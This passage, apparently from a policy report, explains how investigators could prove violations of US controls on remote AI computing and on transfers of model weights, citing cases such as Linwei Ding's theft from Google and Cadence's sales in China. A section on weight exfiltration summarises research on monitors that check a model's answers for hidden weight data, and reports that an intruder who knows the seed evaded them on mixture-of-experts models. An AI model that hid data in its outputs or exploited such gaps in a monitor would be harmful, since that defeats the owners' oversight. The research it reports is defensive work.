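| Nvidia Blackwell, in the GB200 system | About 40,000 | About 300 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, in the GB300 system | About 60,000 | About 200 | 5 × 10^17 |

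The last row differs because a chip's TPP comes from whichever bit length gives the highest result. Nvidia designed Blackwell Ultra to be especially fast at 4-bit operations, which are useful mainly for running finished models. Its TPP therefore overstates how much faster it is than older chips at 16-bit training, so a D:5 company that wants to train models can get more 16-bit computing power below the threshold with older chips.

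For the other chips, the threshold corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs get well below the theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of that speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform this many operations in 90 days:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A cluster at the American threshold would need almost 13 months to perform that many operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26, the level at which the revoked 2023 executive order required reports on large models.

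But a cluster of that size can still train a capable model. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the full training of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with similar arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. About 760 H800s could complete that training in five months. The reported total excludes the company's earlier experiments. Leading models in 2026 also need far more computing power than V3 did.

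The threshold is also far below the amount of computing power Chinese companies are thought to rent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). That is roughly 1,300 times the threshold, and the low end of the estimate, 680,000, is about 900 times. Most of that capacity is probably in clusters so far above the threshold that the exact number of chips won't matter. Precise measurement matters more for smaller customers, and it will become more important if large customers start to split their orders.

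### Reserved, used and peak capacity

TPP measures speed, not total work. A customer that uses 10,000 H100s for one hour exceeds the 12,000,000 figure many times over, while one that uses 700 H100s for two years never reaches it, despite getting more than 1,200 times as many chip-hours. An investigator therefore needs to know how many chips a customer had at the same time.

In the invented chain from Hangzhou to Johor, Tanglin Data rents 1,000 chips from Meru Cloud. Suppose they are H100s and the contract runs for 90 days. Tanglin uses 600 of them on average and 950 at its busiest:

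| Measure | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Peak use | 950 | 15.0 million | Yes |
| Average use | 600 | 9.5 million | No |

The rule concerns a data centre that will "provide" access, which suggests that reserved capacity counts even if the customer doesn't use all of it. For a customer who has no reservation and takes whatever is free, peak use is the closest equivalent. Average use is a poor test of the threshold but the best basis for estimating what the customer could have trained.

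The contract normally gives the number and type of chips, the price, the place and the period. It also shows what Meru expected when it signed, which matters if a rule depends on what Meru knew. It does not show that the chips arrived. In the Megaspeed records, for example, the contracts were worth nearly three times as much as the company's known imports. Meru's reservation system is better evidence of delivery because it should show which machines Meru set aside for Tanglin and when. If the system includes serial numbers, an investigator can match them with the manufacturer's sales records and look up each chip's TPP.

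A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, usually records the account, the start and end times and the number of chips for each job, so its records are the most direct evidence of peak and average use. But a customer that rents whole servers often runs its own scheduler. If Tanglin does this, it has the records, and Meru may see only that the servers are switched on.

Bills are easier to get and are usually kept longer, but a total may not show how many chips were in use at the peak. Suppose Meru charges for actual use and bills Tanglin for 1,296,000 chip-hours. That could mean 600 chips for 90 days, which is below the threshold, or 1,296 chips for about six weeks, which is well above it. An investigator needs the hourly entries behind the invoice to tell which. A flat monthly fee is good evidence of how much capacity was reserved, but not of how much was used.

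Chips also produce telemetry, a stream of measurements such as temperature, power, memory use and how busy the processor is. The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time in which the chip was running at least one task, so it can be 100 per cent while most of the chip's circuits are idle. More detailed counters show how often the circuits for AI arithmetic are active, which gives a much better estimate of the operations performed. Operators tend to collect telemetry to find faults rather than to prove past use, and may delete or average it within weeks.

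Electricity readings are harder for a provider and its customer to falsify together, because the building's operator or the power company may hold a separate copy. Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its standard eight-H100 server. Tanglin's average of 600 chips would fill 75 servers, which could use at most about 1,650 megawatt-hours in 90 days. If the meter on Tanglin's racks recorded 2,500 megawatt-hours, the usage records would almost certainly be too low, unless the idle servers were drawing nearly full power.

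A meter for the whole building is much less useful. Reaching the threshold takes about one megawatt of H100 servers or about half a megawatt of GB200 systems. In a 100-megawatt data centre, either amount could be indistinguishable from the daily variation caused by weather and other customers. Investigators can use meter readings to check the records for a known set of racks, but the readings are unlikely to reveal an unknown customer.

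### What a provider can see of a customer's work

For the threshold, an investigator can often rely on records like these without knowing what the customer was computing. But the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, depends on what the customer was computing. BIS exempts these systems because it considers them less of a threat to national security. They run on the same chips as language models, so an investigator cannot tell from a count of chips whether the exemption applies.

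How much the provider knows about a customer's work depends on what it sells. On a managed training service, the provider runs much of the software and typically records the type of job, the number of chips, how long the job ran, and where the data and finished model are stored. The name of the software may also help identify the work, although customers can give their jobs and files misleading names. The provider may be able to open the files, but its contract or privacy law may forbid that without the customer's consent or a legal order.

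If the provider hosts a finished model and customers send it questions, the provider counts the tokens, which are the pieces of text that go in and come out. An investigator can use this count to roughly estimate the computing power used, since a language model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. For example, a hypothetical D:5 company might send and receive a trillion tokens a month through a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. That would take about 2 × 10^23 operations a month, the work of nearly 200 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, or about a quarter of the threshold. However, the chips would be serving other customers at the same time, and it is unclear whether BIS would treat such use of a model as indirect access to computing power.

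A customer that rents bare servers installs its own operating system and programs, and the provider normally has no account on them. The provider can still measure power and temperature through a separate management chip on each server. It also runs the network, so it can see how much data passes between the servers and how much leaves the building. Large training runs tend to keep all their chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between servers and regular pauses to save progress. A service that answers users' questions is usually busier by day than by night and sends more data out of the building.

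These patterns can be very visible. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of chips could pause or restart together during training, changing the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. But training is becoming harder to distinguish from answering questions. In reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily for recent models, the model generates large numbers of answers during training, so part of a training run can look like ordinary use.

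Confidential computing further limits what the provider can see. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory, so even an administrator with full control of the machine cannot read it. Nvidia's H100 supports this, and in confidential mode it turns off detailed performance counters because they could leak information about the work. The provider can still see the number of servers, hours of use, power consumption and network traffic, but it loses some of the best evidence of what the computing was used for, unless the chip can produce a trustworthy signed record of its use.

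### Experiments in recognising workloads

A program can be identified from the electricity a computer uses while running it. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the power use of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran various scientific test programs. From these readings alone, their method identified particular programs with precision (the share of identifications that are correct) and recall (the share of actual runs that the method finds) of up to 95 per cent. The researchers knew which programs to look for and had examples of each, advantages an investigator would often lack.

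In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, Weiss and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on processor measurements from AI jobs on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The best classifiers identified the type of model in more than 95 per cent of cases. This is closer to what BIS needs, but the cluster's users were researchers with no reason to disguise their work, and the classifiers only had to choose from a fixed list of model types, which might not include what a commercial cluster is running.

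A more recent experiment, *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), showed that encrypted network traffic alone can reveal what people are using language models for. The models send answers to users a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. The two Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to use this information to pick out conversations about money laundering across 28 models, often with near-perfect scores. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one, the classifiers made no false identifications for many of the models, although they found only 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant conversations. Several companies then began adding random text to their answers to hide the pattern, a fairly simple change that can reduce the leak.

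No customer in these experiments tried to pass off language-model training as a recommender system. Genuine recommenders are often recognizable because they store long tables of numbers that represent users and products, and spend much of their time looking up entries instead of doing arithmetic. But some newer recommenders use much the same design as language models. Meta researchers described one in 2024 with 1.5 trillion parameters, and it might be hard to distinguish from a language model by its power and network readings.

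A small error in classification could decide a case. If exempt work does not count towards the threshold, and Tanglin can show that 250 of its 1,000 H100s run a recommender, the other 750 supply just under 11.9 million TPP and need no licence. It is unclear how the exemption would apply if Tanglin ran recommendations on all the chips by day and trained a language model at night.

Even so, false alarms are a smaller problem here than with downloads, because there are far fewer large clusters to check. If 20 of 1,000 clusters broke the rule, a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time about both lawful and unlawful clusters would flag 19 of the 20 violators and 49 lawful clusters. Most of the alerts would be wrong, but an agency could follow up all 68 by asking each customer for its code, a description of its training data and a demonstration of the finished system, and use the answers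 as evidence instead of the alert. A company that really runs a shopping site, for example, should be able to show its recommender working.

### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military unit

A 2025 case shows how much a provider can learn about a customer from its own business records. That August, the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The dispute did not concern export controls, but Microsoft similarly had to prove a customer's purpose without reading the customer's files.

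Microsoft opened a review on 15 August and reported the main results on 25 September. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that reviewers had examined financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and other messages, but not the customer's content. This evidence supported parts of the newspaper's account, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions and services.

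The storage records could show that a customer kept an unusual amount of data in a particular country, but not that the data consisted of phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers. An earlier Microsoft review, which ended in May, had found no evidence that the company's technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The later reviewers had a much more specific allegation to test and knew which unit, services and location to look for.

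The *Guardian* also reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A request in September to inspect the files might therefore have come too late, but Microsoft still had its own records of the storage.

Meru's contracts, bills and e-mails could likewise establish that Tanglin had 1,000 chips, and perhaps that its staff had asked for help training a language model. If nobody at Tanglin told Meru what the chips were for, an investigator would need Tanglin's own files or a witness who had worked on the project.

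## Proving that model weights were taken or passed on

The main product of months of rented computing is usually a set of model weights, which fits in a few files. A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor no longer needs the chips there once it has copied the files to Hangzhou. Someone who steals an American company's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. Weight files are so large that transferring them can be easier to notice than the theft of a drawing, but few export rules now apply to model weights.

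### Which laws still apply to weights

For 22 months the EAR contained a control specifically for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations (Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025). Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse one for all but 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips.

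Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS also told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS formally removed the category only in its November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. In theory BIS could still bring a case over a transfer made in between, but the exporter would answer that the government had publicly promised not to enforce the control.

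Several other laws can still apply:

| Law | What the government must show | Main difficulty with weights |
|---|---|---|
| General EAR restrictions | An embargoed destination, a listed recipient or a prohibited use | Most commercial buyers fall outside them |
| EAR rule on military intelligence | Knowledge of a prohibited use or user, or breach of a BIS letter requiring a licence | A transfer record does not show the intended use |
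| Theft of trade secrets | Theft of a valuable secret, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner | An owner can lawfully send its own weights abroad |
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret, with intent or knowledge that it would benefit a foreign government | The recipient may be a private company |

Unpublished weights have no category of their own, so they probably fall into EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List. If so, an American company may not need a licence to sell its own weights to an ordinary business in Shanghai, but it would need one to send them to Iran or to a company on the Entity List.

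The military-intelligence rule can apply to any item under the EAR, whatever its classification code. BIS can also require a licence by writing to a company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A company that has received such a letter can hardly claim it did not know it needed a licence. But the EAR define technology by its role in developing, producing or using something else, and Mayer Brown note that the letter did not identify what Anthropic's models were needed for. The definition does include the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996. A company could object on the same grounds that its weights are not technology, although BIS had placed 4E091 in the part of its list reserved for technology. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could instead publish technical limits under 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items.

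For stolen weights, trade-secret law is probably the most useful of these because prosecutors do not have to prove an export, or even that the files left the state. They do have to prove that the owner kept the weights secret and that this secrecy made them valuable.

### How long a terabyte takes to send

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. At 10 gigabits per second, sending it takes:

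8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The same calculation gives these times for other connections and levels of precision:

| Bits per parameter | File size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |

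On a data-centre connection, a daily traffic report could help to prove the transfer, but it would arrive long after the file had gone. Only an automatic limit or an alarm that works within minutes could stop it. On an ordinary office connection, the security team might have most of a day to stop the transfer.

Whether a terabyte stands out depends on what the machine normally sends. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text, so a terabyte holds about 250 million of them. A single server that sent this much in 13 minutes would be easy to notice. A storage system that copies each new one-terabyte model to 20 data centres sends 20 terabytes on an ordinary release day, so the useful evidence there is an unfamiliar destination rather than the volume.

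A company can also cap the traffic that leaves the systems where it keeps its weights. This works because weights are much larger than most other secrets. If the cap leaves only one megabit per second unaccounted for, copying out a terabyte takes 93 days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was introducing limits of this kind.

An investigator cannot identify the contents of an encrypted transfer from a traffic record alone. A total close to the size of the weight file suggests that the weights were sent, but compression changes the size, and a backup could be equally large. The investigator would still need the storage system's record of who read the file, or a copy of the weights at the receiving end.

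### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI company, former Google engineer Linwei Ding took documents about the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, but no model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built with graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

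Ding was allowed to read much of this material for his job. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he copied text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the original indictment, alleged more than 500 files. By a hearing in June 2026, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only 105 of the documents were alleged trade secrets.

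Google's monitoring software missed Ding's uploads. The Wire China, a magazine, reports trial testimony that copying and pasting had removed the authors' identifiers and the internal folder name, which the software relied on to flag a file. The software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If that rate held all year, Ding's files were fewer than one in a million of these transfers. An alarm based on volume would probably not have helped either, because even at one megabyte a page, 14,000 pages come to 14 gigabytes, about one seventieth of the one-terabyte model.

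Google had two later chances to catch Ding. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office in California. The network address of Ding's laptop contradicted the badge record, but Google did not notice. In early December 2023, Google's security team spotted 66 newly uploaded files and questioned Ding by video. He said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google found the much larger set of earlier uploads only later that month, after someone outside the company told it that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing.

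Google's old logs then became the core of the case. The first upload was 19 months old and the last was nearly eight months old, so logs kept for only 90 days would have held no record of any of them. Camera footage showed the colleague using Ding's badge. Laptop logs showed Ding deleting thousands of PDF files the morning after Google suspended his network access, but the FBI found copies in his personal accounts after obtaining a warrant. Prosecutors could not use Ding's interview with the FBI because the agents had not read him his rights.

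Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, two days before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Agents searched his home on 6 January. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Timing was a large part of the problem. Ding had finished copying the relevant files in April 2023, but the prosecutors' evidence that he wanted to work with organisations controlled by the Chinese government dated from September 2023 onwards. They argued that he continued the same crime in December by downloading the files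 to his own computer. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

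Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. He was still convicted of theft, but the lack of such evidence would have seriously weakened a case about passing technology to a Chinese company. Similarly, a log that shows an employee copying model weights to a private account can prove that the employee took them, but not that anyone else received them.

The government can also impose sanctions without a trial. On 19 October 2026 it used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, to sanction Ding's company and four entities in the group of its backer, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus. According to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the law covers foreign parties that engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans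 from investing significant sums in the five entities. The State Department could therefore penalise a foreign investor even though prosecutors had not shown at trial that the investor received any files.

### Looking for weights in a model's answers

A server that answers customers' questions has to hold the weights and send data out, so an intruder who controls it could in principle hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. No theft of this kind is publicly known, but researchers have begun to measure how well a company could detect one.

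*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers on a second, trusted server. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, the trusted server should pick the same tokens, so an answer that contains hidden data should sometimes differ from the server's.

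Honest servers also occasionally produce different tokens, because chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The method therefore estimates how likely each token is to have come from an honest server and flags the implausible ones. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process many tokens at once.

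The researchers tested the method on open models with about 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For one 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, they calculated that an intruder could hide less than 0.5 per cent as much data as without the method. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the company might have found the intruder or released a better model.

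The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10^-2, or 1 per cent, but its introduction gives 10^-2 per cent. In a million checks, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would produce about 100.

A follow-up by one of the same researchers and two others deals with false alarms more directly. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers instead of reacting to single tokens. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it updates the score like this:

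new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If the server is honest and 10 per cent of its answers look suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to about 915.

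The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that an honest server ever triggers the alarm is at most 1 in 200, by a theorem from probability, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for errors in estimating q brings the overall limit to 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of customers' questions stay like those in the honest sample, so the company has to measure q again after a major change.

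The researchers tested four open models with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. If the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor detected every stream from every model, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarm on honest streams. Results were much less even for an intruder who knew the seed. The table shows detection within 250 answers at the highest leak rate tested for each model:

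| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

Both models with poor results are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their honest answers contained more mismatches, perhaps because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different part of the model. Four models are too few to establish that as the cause.

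Even the undetected leaks were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, moving one terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens. A password or encryption key is short enough to leak in a few thousand tokens, so this kind of monitoring protects weights much better than it protects small secrets.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 method as an alarm. With one strict threshold for single tokens, it missed every stream from the intruder without the seed but flagged every matching honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine alarms over time. Still, it shows that a method can limit how much data leaves without reliably catching the intruder.

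An alarm would show that the server had not produced its answers in the expected way, but a software fault can also cause this. To prove a theft, the investigator would have to preserve the server and the answers, recover the hidden data and compare it with the weights. The investigator would also have to find out who controlled the customer accounts that received the answers.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

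Sometimes the first sign of theft is a rival's model that behaves suspiciously like the owner's. If the investigator can get both weight files, comparing them directly is the most reliable test. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they give similar answers. Further training of a copied model usually changes each weight only slightly, so traces of the original remain.

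Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer of a model contains thousands of interchangeable units. In two separately trained models, unit 17 of the first should have no more in common with unit 17 of the second than with unit 4,000. The test measures how well the units match in their actual order, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures the match after each shuffle. With 999 shuffles, unrelated models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better in their actual order than in every shuffled version.

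The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified all the related ones, including models that other developers had trained further. They built a second test for models whose weights or structure someone has altered. It detected that Meta had made its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model by cutting down one with 8 billion parameters. This test does not give an exact probability of error, which could make it easier to challenge in court.

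A company that offers its model only online will not hand over the weights, so the investigator may have to compare the model's answers with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models, and checked whether the suspect agreed with the possible parent unusually often. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models that the method identified as derived really were, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters. The share of correct identifications would be lower in an investigation where few of the suspect models were really derived from the possible parent.

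Further training changes a model's answers more easily than its weights, but the answers can still contain strong evidence. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) relied on models' tendency to remember best the text they saw late in training. They tested more than 40 further-trained versions of two families of open models to see whether each one's memory matched the order of the original model's training data. In all but six cases, the chance of such a close match between unrelated models was about 1 in 100 million or less. To use this method, the owner needs good records of its training data and a way to estimate the probability that the suspect model assigns to a given text.

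Before releasing a model, its owner can also plant a mark by training it to give odd, fixed answers to a few secret prompts. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2024) showed on 11 models that such marks could survive further training. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each answer, the chance of three matches would be one in a billion. A missing mark proves nothing either way, because the suspect may have trained it out by accident.

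The owner should be able to prove that it chose the prompts beforehand. Otherwise the suspect can argue that somebody tried thousands of prompts and kept the three that matched. The owner could rebut that argument without revealing the prompts by giving an outside party a dated hash of the list before release.

Unusual training data can leave a similar mark by accident. In June 2024, students at Stanford withdrew their model, Llama 3-V, after the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 accused them of copying theirs. The students' model could read ancient characters from bamboo strips held at Tsinghua University, and it made the same mistakes as the Chinese model. The Chinese developers had photographed and labelled the characters themselves and had not published the data.

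### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A weaker comparison caused a much larger dispute a year later. On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Within days an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba published in 2024. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

To get that figure, HonestAGI calculated how widely the weights in the attention mechanism were spread in each layer, and then checked whether the spread rose and fell in the same pattern from the first layer to the last in both models. The comparison used a few dozen numbers rather than billions of individual weights. Two companies that use similar designs and training methods could get similar patterns without copying. Critics reported that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs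 of models from different companies.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied on 5 July that it had trained Pangu on top of another company's model. It said some of the code came from open-source projects and it had followed their licences. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had copied Qwen models and relabelled them. The writer's identity and claims remain unconfirmed, and no court or neutral body is known to have settled the dispute.

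The correlation was a reasonable ground for investigation but was far from proof. Because both companies had published their weights, anyone could run a stronger test. Huawei could also have released dated checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, to show that the model had developed from random numbers.

Even proof of copying would not have shown an illegal transfer, because Alibaba had published that version of Qwen under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence allows companies to modify and sell the model if they keep the required notices. At worst, the copying would probably have shown a breach of the licence and a misleading account of the model's origin.

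### Who copied the weights, and when

Derivation tests compare two models and don't show who handled the files. Suppose a test proves that a model in Hangzhou comes from an American company's unpublished weights. An employee or an intruder may have taken them, or a customer with a lawful copy may have passed it on. The Hangzhou company may also have bought the weights from someone who bought them from the thief.

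A test that finds two models' weights are closely related may not show which model came first. Either could be derived from the other, or both could come from a third model that somebody published. The owner needs dated checkpoints and training logs to show that its own model is the original.

Checkpoints can also narrow down when the weights were copied. Suppose the American company saved one on 3 March and deleted it on 10 March, and the model released in Hangzhou on 1 June matches it better than any earlier or later checkpoint. Somebody must have copied the weights from the company's storage during that week, unless another copy existed. The investigator can then list everyone who could read the file then and look for large transfers. The file may have reached China at any time up to 1 June, so the date of the export is much less certain.

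A test usually cannot identify the source of a leaked model. The main exception is when the owner has put a different mark in each customer's copy, because the mark then shows whose copy leaked. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called Miqu online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked, but he did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. A mark of this kind identifies only the customer. It cannot show which employee leaked the copy or whether an intruder stole it.

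### Published weights and training on outputs

If the owner has published its weights, a perfect match is very little evidence of an export violation. Anyone could have downloaded them lawfully, and the EAR generally do not cover published files. The useful evidence is the licence that came with the model and any record that the user accepted it.

Leaked weights are harder to classify because the EAR do not settle whether a public leak counts as publication. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. A company that built on Llama that spring could have received the files from Meta, the forum or a friend. A derivation test would give the same result in each case, so an investigator would need the company's download records or messages to identify the source.

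Comparing weights usually won't show that one model was trained on another's answers, which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing, because the new model has its own weights or weights derived from a third model. Similar answers are also weak evidence, because the internet contains a lot of text written by well-known models, and a developer can collect it without opening an account with the model's provider.

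The owner can improve its chances by watermarking its model's answers, which means slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that readers do not notice. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that traces of the pattern can pass into a model trained on the answers. When they had the suspect model's weights, they could detect these traces with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, even if only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. Such a result shows that the developer used the owner's text, but a third party could have collected it. To show that the developer collected the answers itself, an investigator would need account records, payment details and the developer's own training files.

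## Proving what the supplier knew and choosing a penalty

BIS can often impose a civil penalty without proving what the supplier knew or intended. But its remote access rule applies only when the supplier has "knowledge" of who will use the chips, and a criminal conviction requires wilfulness. The Cadence case is the best public example of proving a company's state of mind from its own records.

### Cadence and its customer in Changsha

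Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips, and licenses ready-made parts of chip designs. From 2002 its Chinese subsidiary supplied the Central South CAD Center (CSCC) in Changsha. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, CSCC was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS put the university on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 because it had used American parts in the TianHe supercomputers, which BIS linked to nuclear explosive activities.

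From that day suppliers needed a licence to send the university anything subject to the EAR. Cadence China kept supplying CSCC for more than five years without one. BIS counted 56 transactions worth $45.3 million. About 70 per cent of that was hardware that Cadence China sold or lent, $10.8 million was chip designs, and only $2.6 million was software sales.

Several Cadence employees knew about the restriction and helped hide the customer's identity, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). The company's export control officer e-mailed staff about the listing on the day it took effect. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 an account executive offered a professor at the university a choice of names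 for future projects, and the professor kept CSCC. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly e-mail that linked CSCC to the Chinese army and resend it without the reference.

Cadence's compliance staff found the connection in 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers led them to review Chinese accounts. They found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained university e-mail addresses and records of equipment installed on the campus. Cadence stopped supplying CSCC that September.

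Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate company and obtained its written assurance that no listed party would use the products. But one employee described CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer", and the same university professor was the contact for both. By transferring software and designs to Phytium, Cadence broke General Prohibition Ten, an EAR rule against dealing in an item while knowing that someone has already violated the regulations in connection with it. Cadence stopped before transferring any hardware, a few weeks after BIS subpoenaed it.

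The last three of the 61 civil charges concerned downloads by Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chip maker Mikron. Gaps in Cadence's systems still allowed all three to download its software after BIS had listed them, but Cadence had withheld the keys needed to run most of it. BIS did not allege, and did not need to allege, that anyone at Cadence knew about these downloads.

### How BIS established awareness without a confession

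Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge under the EAR, and an investigator can infer it if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. BIS's order does not quote any employee confessing to investigators. Its evidence came mostly from records that staff had made for ordinary business reasons:

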